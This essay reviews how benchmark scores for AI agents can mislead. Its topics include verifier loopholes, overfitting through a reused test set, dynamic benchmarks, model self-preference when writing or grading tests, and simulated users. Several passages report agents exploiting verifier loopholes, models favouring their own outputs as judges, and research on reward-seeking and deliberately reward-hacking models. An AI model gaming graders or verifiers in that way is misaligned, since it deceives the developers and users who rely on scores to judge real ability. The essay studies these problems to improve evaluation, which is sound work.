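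A loophole in a verifier can produce rare but large errors. Suppose the variants' true pass rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. One variant in a hundred also uses a loophole that adds 30 points to its score. A team that tests 5 variants and keeps the highest scorer can expect an agent whose true pass rate is about 2.8 points above average. With 50 variants, the gain rises to about 3.5 points. With 500, it falls to about 2.7, because some variants have almost certainly found the loophole and the team ends up choosing among those few.

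In this example the extra testing is merely wasted. But suppose using the loophole also makes a variant's real work 10 points worse, while its score still rises by 30. Testing 500 variants would then leave the team with an agent about 7 points worse than one picked at random. Bigger test sets wouldn't help, because the loophole adds the same amount to the score however many tasks there are. The team would have to find the loophole and close it.

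### Using one test set again and again

In the examples so far, the team built all its variants before seeing any scores. If a team fixes *k* submissions in advance, the probability that any of their scores on *n* independent tasks is wrong by more than *ε* is at most 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*). About 1,700 tasks are enough to keep all 100 scores within 5 percentage points of their true values, with 95% confidence, when *k* is 100.

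This bound no longer applies when developers look at each score before deciding what to try next, as they normally do. In an extreme case, someone who knows nothing takes a test of 500 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. They submit random lists of answers, keeping each list that scores above 50% and reversing every answer in each list that scores below 50%. The resulting lists average about 51.8% on these 500 questions. Taking a majority vote of 100 such lists on each question gives a score of about 64%. With 400 lists, the vote scores about 76%, while the best single list scores only about 57%. On new questions, the lists and the votes would all score 50%.

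A developer who keeps only the prompt changes that raise the score collects lucky results in a similar way, although agent tasks seldom have answers that someone can simply reverse.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) looked for a leaderboard that could resist this. They had in mind competitions on Kaggle, a site where participants submit predicted labels for a test set and see their scores. Kaggle limited how often people could submit and how precisely it showed scores, and it used a separate part of the test set for the final ranking. That protected the final ranking but not the public one.

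In the Ladder, the organiser chooses a step size, say 5 points, and compares the score of each new submission with the participant's best published score. If the new score is better by more than the step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old score again. For a participant with a published score of 60%, a submission that scores 63% leaves the published score at 60%, and one that scores 66% raises it to 65%.

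This works because participants can base their next move only on what they see. With a step of size *η*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the published score can improve only about 1/*η* times, and each time it can take only about 1/*η* values. However cleverly participants react, there is a limited number of paths the competition can follow, and therefore a limited number of submissions that could ever occur. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed submissions to all of these at once. With a suitable step size, they prove that the published best score is very likely to be within

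O((log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3))

of the true best score so far. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log(*k*)/*n*)^(1/2). If the leaderboard shows every score, by contrast, the error can grow in proportion to √*k*.

The guarantee is too weak to be much use for today's agent benchmarks. Under Blum and Hardt's inequality, keeping the error within 5 points after 100 submissions, with 95% confidence, takes about 280,000 tasks. With 500 tasks, the guarantee only keeps the error within about 42 points. These are worst-case figures, and the method did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments, which used a version that doesn't require choosing a step size and publishes a score only if it is a statistically significant improvement. Under a deliberate attack, Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's had only a small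 bias. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

The proof also assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, which is doubtful for SWE-bench, whose tasks come from just twelve projects. If each team has its own Ladder, no team may use more than one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy. Blum and Hardt suggest a more conservative design that avoids this problem by using one Ladder for each rank.

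A more serious limit for agents is that the Ladder controls only what developers learn from scores. Developers who can read the tasks, the verifiers or the logs of failed attempts learn far more than they would from scores, and the theorem doesn't limit overfitting to that information. The Ladder also has a drawback for honest developers, because it doesn't confirm a real 1-point improvement. Theory can't establish how much overfitting happens in practice, so researchers study it by collecting fresh tasks.

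### When publishing a score changes what it measures

Blum and Hardt assume that a submission's true quality and the kind of task it faces stay the same whatever the leaderboard shows, which is often untrue. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one place will change the wind, so the old measurements will no longer be accurate.

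Machine-learning theorists call this performative prediction. The data come from a distribution *D*(*θ*) that depends on the published rule *θ*, rather than from a fixed distribution *D* as in ordinary prediction. A rule is stable if it is still the best one for the data that appear after its publication.

Suppose buyers want agents that would solve at least 70% of new tasks, and benchmark scores are at first accurate. The buyers announce that they will consider only agents scoring at least 70%. Developers then tune their agents to the benchmark, which can add up to 5 points to the score without improving the agent. Agents that would solve only 65% of new tasks can now qualify. The buyers notice and raise the threshold to 75%. Developers still tune their agents, but only agents that would solve at least 70% of new tasks can reach 75%. This rule is stable, and the buyers get the agents they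 wanted even though the scores are inflated.

The outcome depends on how strongly developers react to a higher threshold. If they tuned their agents to score one point higher for each point added to the threshold, agents with a true rate of 65% would always qualify, so no threshold would work and buyers would need a different test.

### Adding the tasks that models fail

Benchmark organisers can react to the models too. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for tasks that the current models fail and add them to the next version. The organisers hope this will keep the test hard and make developers continue to fix real weaknesses.

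Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied whether this leads to better models. Their models are classifiers, programs that assign a label to each example, but one can think of the examples as tasks. Model building and data collection alternate:

1. Developers build a model that fails at most a share *ε* of the current test.
2. Annotators find all the tasks that this model fails, out of every task of interest.
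3. The next test is an equal mixture of the original tasks and the failures from each round so far.

The final product is a majority vote of all the models. Shirali and colleagues assume that annotators find every failure, which is very generous and so makes the negative results stronger. They also assume at first that a perfect model exists.

If developers could always reach zero errors on the current test, three rounds would be enough for a majority vote of the three models to always be correct. Each new model would succeed on every task that earlier models had failed, so no two models would fail the same task.

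When the error rate *ε* is small, the first three rounds still reduce it greatly. The vote is wrong only when at least two of the three models fail the same task. Half of the second test consists of tasks the first model failed, so the second model can fail at most a fraction 2*ε* of those tasks. Both models therefore fail at most *ε* × 2*ε* of all tasks. Similar reasoning for the other two pairs gives the vote a total error rate of at most 11*ε*². With an *ε* of 1%, the error rate falls from 1% to at most 0.11%. This bound assumes that the original tasks represent all tasks of interest, and it gets worse if they don't.

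After three rounds, however, progress can stall. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, *ε* is 10%, and the first model fails 1,000 tasks, including a blind spot of 100 that the developers' methods handle badly. The second test gives half its weight to the original tasks, where the blind spot makes up 1%, and half to the failures, where it makes up 10%, so the blind spot counts for 5.5% of the whole test. The second model can fail the entire blind spot and still have 4.5 points of its 10% allowance left. That is enough to fail 900 tasks that the first model got right, since each of these now has half its original weight.

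The second model has then also failed 1,000 tasks, including the same 100. The same pattern can continue for eleven models, until each task outside the blind spot has been failed by exactly one model. A majority vote gets all of those tasks right but always fails the blind spot, so the error is 1%, or *ε*², after both three rounds and eleven.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any number of rounds and any weights in the mixture and the vote, there are cases in which the error is at least *ε*²/8. They attribute this to a kind of forgetting, since later models need not retain what earlier ones got right. The theorem shows only that progress can stall, so they also ran simulations on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, and SNLI, which contains sentence pairs. They kept only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so that a perfect solution existed.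 The majority vote's error fell at first but did not reach zero on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, sequences that started badly tended to stay bad.

Wrong answer keys make the problem worse. Suppose 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no tasks have random answers. A model will disagree with about 250 of them. If it fails only 50 of the others, 83% of its recorded failures come from tasks with random answers. The share of such tasks will rise from 5% of the original test to 44% of the next one. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random answers is larger than *ε*, these tasks can take up a substantial part of the test for many rounds. An agent benchmark with faulty verifiers would face the same problem if its maintainers collected failures without checking them.

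The study also offers a design that does better. The organisers run the three-round process, combine its models by a vote, and treat the result as a single model. They collect that model's failures, mix them with the original tasks, and run another three rounds. Once they have three combined models, they combine those by a vote too. This brings the error down to the order of *ε*³, again if the original tasks are representative. Shirali and colleagues show that the error can be as high as *ε*³/2, so the design does not guarantee *ε*⁴, the square of what three rounds achieve.

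The method takes nine rounds of data collection instead of three. The organisers can't save time by running the three parts at once, because annotators working separately might find the same weaknesses. A further layer would take 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no real dynamic benchmark with more than 20. The method also combines nine models by majority vote. This is straightforward for labels, but nine coding agents would produce nine different patches, and it is unclear how to take a majority of those.

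### Whom a failure filter penalises

Shirali and colleagues judge a benchmark by whether it leads to better models. A test built from models' failures can meet that standard and still compare models unfairly.

Take 500 web tasks and 500 coding tasks. Model A has an 80% chance of solving each web task and a 40% chance of solving each coding task, while model B has the opposite strengths. Both would score 60% on the full set. To make the test harder, the builders run A once and keep only the tasks it fails, which leaves about 100 web tasks and 300 coding tasks. They then test both models afresh:

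| | Web tasks solved | Coding tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 120 of 300 | 50% |
| Model B | 40 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 70% |

B now leads by 20 points, although the models were equally good on the original tasks. A's failures, which were mostly in coding, determined the mix of tasks.

If the builders keep only tasks that both A and B fail, the web and coding tasks balance again and the two models tie. But a third model may still gain an unfair advantage. Suppose each model either always solves a given task or always fails it, and each solves half of the tasks, independently of the others. A and B then score zero on the tasks they both fail, while an equally able third model scores 50%. Real models share many weaknesses, which makes the effect smaller. Harbor-Index's difficulty filter, which used attempts by three companies' models, could produce this kind of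 bias.

This problem is known from older datasets that builders made harder by removing examples that were easy for a particular model. Shirali and colleagues note that such datasets can be biased, citing a 2022 paper by Phang and colleagues. The simplest precaution is to filter with models that won't appear on the leaderboard, though models closely related to the filtering models may share their disadvantage.

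### Training on many environments

Bellemare and colleagues wanted varied environments so that a program couldn't succeed with tricks that worked in only one. Training in varied environments should also discourage such tricks, but it may encourage something else.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures behind these changes and is meant to help developers find the ones that make unwanted traits more common.

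*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, which means aiming for whatever the grader rewards even if the user or developer wants something else. It hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If 100,000 training rollouts are split evenly across 10 environments, each environment gets 10,000, which is plenty for a model to learn a trick that works only there. If they are split across 10,000 environments, each gets ten, and the model has little chance to learn such a trick. But a habit of working out what the verifier checks and then satisfying it can earn reward in all 100,000 rollouts in either case, and so can a habit of reading instructions carefully. Variety therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, whether or not developers want those general strategies.

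In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate even if it is rarer at the start of training, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

Experiments on reward-seeking have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach models that their grader preferred one thing and that users or some other authority preferred another, then measured whose preferences the models' behaviour shifted towards. Apollo Research reports that the average shift towards the grader was 33% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86% for a version deliberately trained to reward-hack. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning,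 but did not find the effect. That was a small course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward.

Neither experiment tests the hypothesis about variety. To test it, researchers would have to train copies of one model for the same number of rollouts, some on a few environments and some on many, and compare how much each copy favours its grader.

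If the hypothesis is right, adding more environments to a benchmark won't expose the problem. An agent that has learned to satisfy verifiers in general would also do well in an unfamiliar environment with the same kind of verifier. Evaluators would need tasks where satisfying the verifier leads to different actions than doing what the user wants, and an independent way to check which the agent did.

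## Experiments on models that write or grade their own tests

Researchers measure self-bias by letting language models write or grade tests and comparing the results with those from other sources. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this for translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish) from a prompt asking for varied topics, lengths and styles. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations from 1 to 6.

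Xu and colleagues ranked the translations of each text by grade, then averaged the ranks. Lower ranks are better, and tied translations share the better rank.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. If *θ*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s average rank on model *j*'s test and there are *n* models, model *i*'s self-bias is

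*θ*ᵢᵢ − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *θ*ᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other models. A negative number means that the model ranks itself better than its peers rank it. Gemini's self-bias is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2, or −0.261. GPT's is −0.294 and Claude's is −0.550. These averages hide one exception, since Gemini showed no self-bias on Kurdish (0.005).

### Writing the test and grading it

A model could score higher by writing texts that suit it or by grading its own translations generously. To separate these two effects, Xu and colleagues kept the model-written texts but graded the translations with MetricX-QE, a neural network built only for that purpose. They also had the models grade translations of texts that people had written.

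| Model | Writing alone | Grading alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.302 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.443 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.303 | −0.550 |

For all three models, self-bias was significantly stronger when the model both wrote and graded the test than when it only wrote it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. For Gemini and GPT, however, self-bias was larger still when the model only graded. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the grading experiment directly with the others because it used different texts. The results show that each role can cause self-bias, but not how the two combine.

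### Why repetitive texts favour their author

The models wrote repetitively in these languages despite instructions to vary their texts. 22.3% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts and 5.8% of GPT's got stuck repeating a phrase, while none of Claude's did. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini translated the repetition as "carrying out various other activities", a sensible repair. Gemini was slightly better than the other models at repairing its own broken texts. In Aymara, 90% of its translations still contained the repetition, compared with 94% for each of the others.

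Even when the texts had no defects, a model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. A test made of variations on a few patterns is in effect a much smaller test. If the model that wrote it translates those patterns well, it gains an advantage on nearly every text. A more varied test would also include patterns that suit the other models better.

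Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the 50 most similar of each model's 200 texts with the 50 most varied. On the similar texts, the self-bias from writing alone was −0.240 for Gemini, −0.296 for GPT and −0.205 for Claude. On the varied texts, it was −0.170, −0.195 and 0.045 respectively. Filtering for variety therefore helps, though it requires writing about four times as many texts as the test needs. It does much less to reduce the bias from grading. When Claude also graded the translations, its self-bias was still −0.600 on the varied texts, and GPT's did not change significantly.

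A model can also avoid texts that it finds hard. When Xu and colleagues asked for a reference translation along with each text, the models wrote texts that they could translate better. Gemini's error score on its own Bemba texts was 2.73 when it also wrote the reference translation and 8.49 when it wrote only the text. Asking only for the text removes the incentive to write easier texts, but all three models still favoured themselves.

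The effect depends heavily on language. When the models wrote in English, their vocabularies were about equally varied, and self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero for translation into Bemba and Aymara. Most agent benchmarks have English instructions, so the large figures for Bemba are a poor guide to self-bias on those benchmarks. Writing in English doesn't guarantee varied tasks, however, because a model can describe the same few problems in many different words.

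### Wrong answers, question choice and style

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares model-written tests that have answer keys with tests made by people. It divides a model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, to adjust for the test's difficulty. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-made test. Suppose a model scores 72% on its own test and 66% on the human-made one, and the reference models average 60% on both. The ratios are 1.20 and 1.10, so the self-bias is 0.10.

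Seven models wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, using the human-made MATH benchmark as the baseline, and 0.058 in language understanding, using MMLU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately. To test the effect of wrong answers, they kept the human-written questions but replaced the answer key with the model's own answers. To test the effect of question domain, they kept the model's questions but had another model, o3-mini, reword them and supply the answers. To test the effect of style, they had the model reword the human-written questions and kept the human answers.

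| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wrong answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answers contributed most to the bias. The three figures for mathematics add up to 0.137, more than the total bias, so they overlap or depend on one another. Yuan and colleagues say that wrong answers account for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, but these are shares of the sum rather than of the total bias. The estimate for question domain uses o3-mini in place of people.

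The effect of wrong answers has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose model 1 gives answer *y* with probability *p*₁(*y*), and model 2 does so with probability *p*₂(*y*). If model 1 writes the key and later answers the question independently, the chance of a match is Σ *p*₁(*y*)². If model 2 writes the key, model 1 matches it with probability Σ *p*₁(*y*)*p*₂(*y*). Averaged over the two models, the advantage of having written the key is

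½ Σ (*p*₁(*y*) − *p*₂(*y*))²,

which can't be negative. If model 1 answers A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and model 2 answers A 20% of the time and B otherwise, they match their own keys 63% of the time on average and each other's 38% of the time. The correct answer doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. The result holds only on average, though. A model that is unsure of an answer may match a more confident model's key better than its own.

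### Mixing tests from several models

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, has several models write tests together:

1. Each model lists features that questions could vary in, such as topic or number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Every model then sees all the lists and merges them into a broader one, which guides the questions it writes.
2. A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question without changing its meaning.
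3. All the models answer each question. The model that wrote the question reads their answers and reasoning, then settles on a final answer for the key.
4. The builders combine the tests, starting with equal weights. They calculate every model's average result on the combined test and see how closely the results on each separate test correlate with it. Tests with higher correlations get more weight. The builders repeat this until the weights settle, then draw questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

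Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' results on generated and human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the method uses about 30% more tokens.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered it from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests with equal weights then lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.014. The drop from mixing is partly arithmetic, because each model wrote only a fifth of the questions in an equal mixture of five tests. An evaluator short of time could get much of the benefit by pooling questions from several models.

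However, the weights favour tests that agree with the majority, so they could amplify a mistake that most of the models share. Correcting the answer key raised its accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. About one answer in ten was apparently still wrong, though fewer of those errors may have favoured the question's author.

### Peers or people as the baseline

The two definitions of self-bias have opposite signs and different units, so we can't compare their results to tell which experiment found more self-bias. Xu and colleagues' −0.261 is about a quarter of a place in a ranking, while Yuan and colleagues' 0.103 is about a tenth of an average model's score.

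A peer baseline takes little work and can be used where no human-made test exists, but peers can be biased too. Suppose the true order of three models is A, B, C, and each model puts itself first and orders the other two correctly. A's ranking of itself is right, but both peers put A second, so A's self-bias is measured as −1. When a judge moves itself up a place, it pushes another model down a place, which makes that model look more self-biased. With *n* models and no ties, the average measured self-bias is therefore *n*/(*n* − 1) times the average self-promotion, or 1.5 times with three models. Comparing peers also can't reveal an error they all share. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures relative self-preference, not distance from the truth.

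Human-made tests avoid both problems but may be contaminated. Yuan and colleagues applied a statistical check for contamination and found signs of it in two of their seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. A contaminated model scores too high on the human-made test, so its self-bias looks too small. The other models look worse by comparison, which exaggerates their self-bias. A new, private test written by people would be a better baseline, but builders turned to models because such tests are expensive.

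### Judges that favour their own answers

Newer models still favour their own answers when they grade. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers, shown in random order without the models' names. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Those judges were also moving their own answers up, which pushed the others down, so the models probably raised their own answers by closer to 1.07 positions on average.

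Showing the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 positions, so hiding names does not remove it. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was smaller (0.53 to 0.62 positions) and did not clearly change with the length of the conversation.

Judge models may also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models, with no model judging its own output. Qwen and Yi answers both gained 7.6 percentage points from a related judge. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen answers in 62% of comparisons, compared with 54.4% for the other families' judges. For Yi answers, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Across the four families, the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Without the other families' judges for comparison, Qwen's better answers could be mistaken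 for bias, because the Qwen judge supported other families much less than its own, while the Yi judge supported Yi answers about as often as the rest.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, a judge's model gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave each token of an unrelated model's answer. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof of the cause. Answer order was a more obvious problem, as judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers were swapped.

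Precise criteria don't remove self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to predict whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When a program failed, eight of the twelve judges were significantly more likely to have wrongly predicted a pass if they had written the program. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own programs as with others', but it was right 97% of the time, so few of its verdicts were affected. Some of this may be repeated error rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstood a problem while writing the program might misunderstand it again while grading.

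Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for self-preference, the tendency to favor their own answers, on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes they were more biased. Comparing answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, used both people and unrelated judges as baselines and found no significant self-preference in any of three model families. Self-preference is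 common enough that evaluators should check for it, but its size depends on the model and the task.

### Judges of agents

The evidence on agents is more mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges graded agents handling customer complaints. Each favored agents from its own family most, although GPT-5's preference was much weaker than the others'. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a Claude judge with a GPT judge on customer-service conversations. The Claude judge scored Claude agents relatively higher, by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. With only two judges, the gap could come from the Claude judge scoring Claude agents too high, the GPT judge scoring them too low, or both. The two judges' rankings of the agents still correlated at 0.92, so the choice of judge affected the scores more than the overall order.

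Two studies in which models judged records of agents' actions found no consistent self-preference. In *PADMÉ* (2026), one of three judges was 9.1 points more accurate on its own attempts, one showed almost no difference, and one was 15.7 points less accurate. Differences in the difficulty of the attempts probably explain most of this. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) adjusted for difficulty by comparing how often each judge and the other judges passed failed attempts. A Qwen judge was harsher on its own family's agent, and a GPT-5-mini judge showed no difference overall.

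*WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents on office work, used GPT-5.6 Sol both as an agent and as the grader. The grader agreed with human experts 96.3% of the time on its own work, 93.8% on Grok's and 91.3% on Claude Opus's. The report on the benchmark cites this as a sign that the grader didn't favor its own work. But agreement rates don't show whether the grader's errors were too lenient or too harsh. If most of its errors on Opus's work were too harsh, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have gained an advantage.

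Agents' records may give judges less opportunity for self-preference than essays or medical advice do. The records contain less of the model's own prose, and they include tool results and file changes, which are the same whichever model reads them. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for example by having judges grade the same attempts with and without the agent's commentary.

### Simulated users

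In many agent benchmarks, a language model also plays the customer. Tau-bench, the predecessor of Tau2-Bench, gives this model private instructions, such as which order to return and why. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the shop's rules and change a database, which a program then checks. The program is independent of both models, but the conversation still depends on when the simulated customer reveals information and when it stops.

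In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks in which another model plays the customer, and changed only the customer model. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated customers. Each task was run only once with each customer, but if the customers had been equally easy to serve, chance would typically have produced a range of at most about 6 points.

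In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. The most common fault was revealing information too early. One customer opened by giving a name and telephone number before the agent had asked. Such faults lowered the success rate by only 4 points on average, so they hardly affected the benchmark score. But in successful conversations with such customers, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it received the same credit for an easier task.

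In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to replace the simulated customers in 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest of these. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite three times as often. People gave less information at once and complained more when things went wrong.

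Simulators are hard to make more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues described these differences in one model's prompt, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with real people, apparently because those models followed the task instructions poorly. Zhou and colleagues' participants were also playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake might behave differently.

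Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated customers underestimated an agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They grouped tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

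Chance explains part of the first difference. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks that failed five times in a row would have an average true rate of 14% rather than 0. Chance does not explain the second difference, since the expected rate after three successes in five attempts would be 57%. But each group had only three tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The agent also succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers also resembled speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely, so a benchmark that uses only simulated customers could miss this difference.

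None of this proves that an agent benefits when its own model plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.8% when GPT-4o was also the customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results show no sign of an advantage, but they cover only one agent. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle other people's emotions, two simulators each gave a higher score to their own model. The simulators also did the scoring, so the advantage may not have come from the conversations.

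An agent might also adapt to a particular simulator through training. In an exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), two copies of a small model each did better with the simulated customer they had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. The differences were within the noise, and each copy had been trained only once. To settle this, researchers would need to pair agents from several model families with simulators from the same families and let a program check the outcomes. This is becoming more important because, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) notes, simulated users now appear in tests of coding and office work too.

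### How far the results reach agents

Most of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured came from wrong answers, which agent benchmarks can partly guard against with checks like Harbor's oracle run. A familiar style also can't raise the score when the verifier runs code.

When one model writes both the reference solution and the tests, an oracle run can't reveal a mistake that appears in both. Suppose a model writes a task that asks for a function to count the days between two dates. It assumes that both dates count and writes the solution and tests accordingly, so the solution passes. Later, an agent built on the same model may make the same assumption and pass, while another agent counts only one of the dates and fails. The instruction supports either reading, so the verifier is rewarding agreement with the task's author. Reviewers, including models that look for broken tasks, may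 catch such cases, but a reviewer from the same model family could easily make the same assumption.

Checking answers by running code also doesn't make the choice of tasks independent of the model. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that could choose its own tasks. Over repeated runs it made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for testing perfect and square numbers. It solved these tasks very well, but they are all common programming exercises that its model had probably seen many times in training. Verifying the answers perfectly would give an accurate score, but only on an easy and narrow set of tasks. Agents that generate their own training tasks could end up with a similarly narrow set.

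*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) has some of the most direct evidence on agents. It tests how well they use real software tools, on tasks written by several model families, and compares each model's pass^3 score on its own family's tasks with its score on the rest. The average difference was only 0.5 points, but individual differences were large. GPT-5.4-mini did 28.2 points better on its own family's tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the others. Its family's tasks were about 15% of the test and raised its overall score to 50.3%, clearly ahead of the third-placed model. Without them, the two models would have been level.

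This comparison has the same flaw that Awuni and colleagues found in simple measures of judge bias. If the GLM tasks were easier than the rest, every agent would do better on them, and GLM-5.1's advantage would not be self-bias. If the Claude tasks were harder, a real advantage for Claude Haiku 4.5 might not show in its scores. A fairer measure would take the gap between GLM-5.1's two scores and subtract the average gap for unrelated agents on the same two sets of tasks. For example, if unrelated agents also scored 15 points higher on the GLM tasks, GLM-5.1's self-bias would be 10.5 points rather than 25.5.

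Yuan and colleagues separated the effects of wrong answers, question domain and style, but apparently nobody has yet done this for agents that work over many steps. Such an experiment would need several models to write full tasks, including environments and verifiers, and people to write a comparable set. Every agent would then attempt every task several times in the same scaffold. Researchers could swap in human-written verifiers to measure the effect of faulty grading, and have people rewrite the instructions to measure the effect of style. Any remaining advantage would probably come from the choice of tasks, which running code can't fix.

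## Feedback loops between testing, training and use

The experiments on self-bias each covered a single round, in which a model wrote or graded a test and researchers measured the effect. Companies that build agents go through many rounds, in which they change an agent because of its results and the changed agent then affects what they test next. This can help them find and fix real weaknesses quickly, but it can also raise scores faster than it improves ability.

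### Turning failures into tests

A team with an agent in use can take a failure from its bug tracker or support queue, write a task that reproduces it, and change the prompt, scaffold or model until the agent passes. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks of this kind. Once the agent solves a task reliably, the team moves the task to a regression suite, a set of tests that it runs after every change. The agent should pass close to 100% of these tests, so a drop means something has broken. Without the suite, a team that fixes one problem can easily cause another and learn about it only when customers complain.

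Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, describe a Google tool that leaves most of this work to a coding agent. They used it to test how a travel-planning agent handled customers who changed their dates, hotel or number of travellers partway through a conversation. The planner had no real customers yet, so another model played them in 25 conversations. By the tool's count, the planner ignored the change in 21% of cases, which was four conversations. In three of the four, it had stored the new details correctly but repeated the old ones in its final message. The coding agent proposed adding three sentences to the planner's prompt, telling it to check its reply against the customer's latest request. After a developer approved them, the failure rate fell to 5%.

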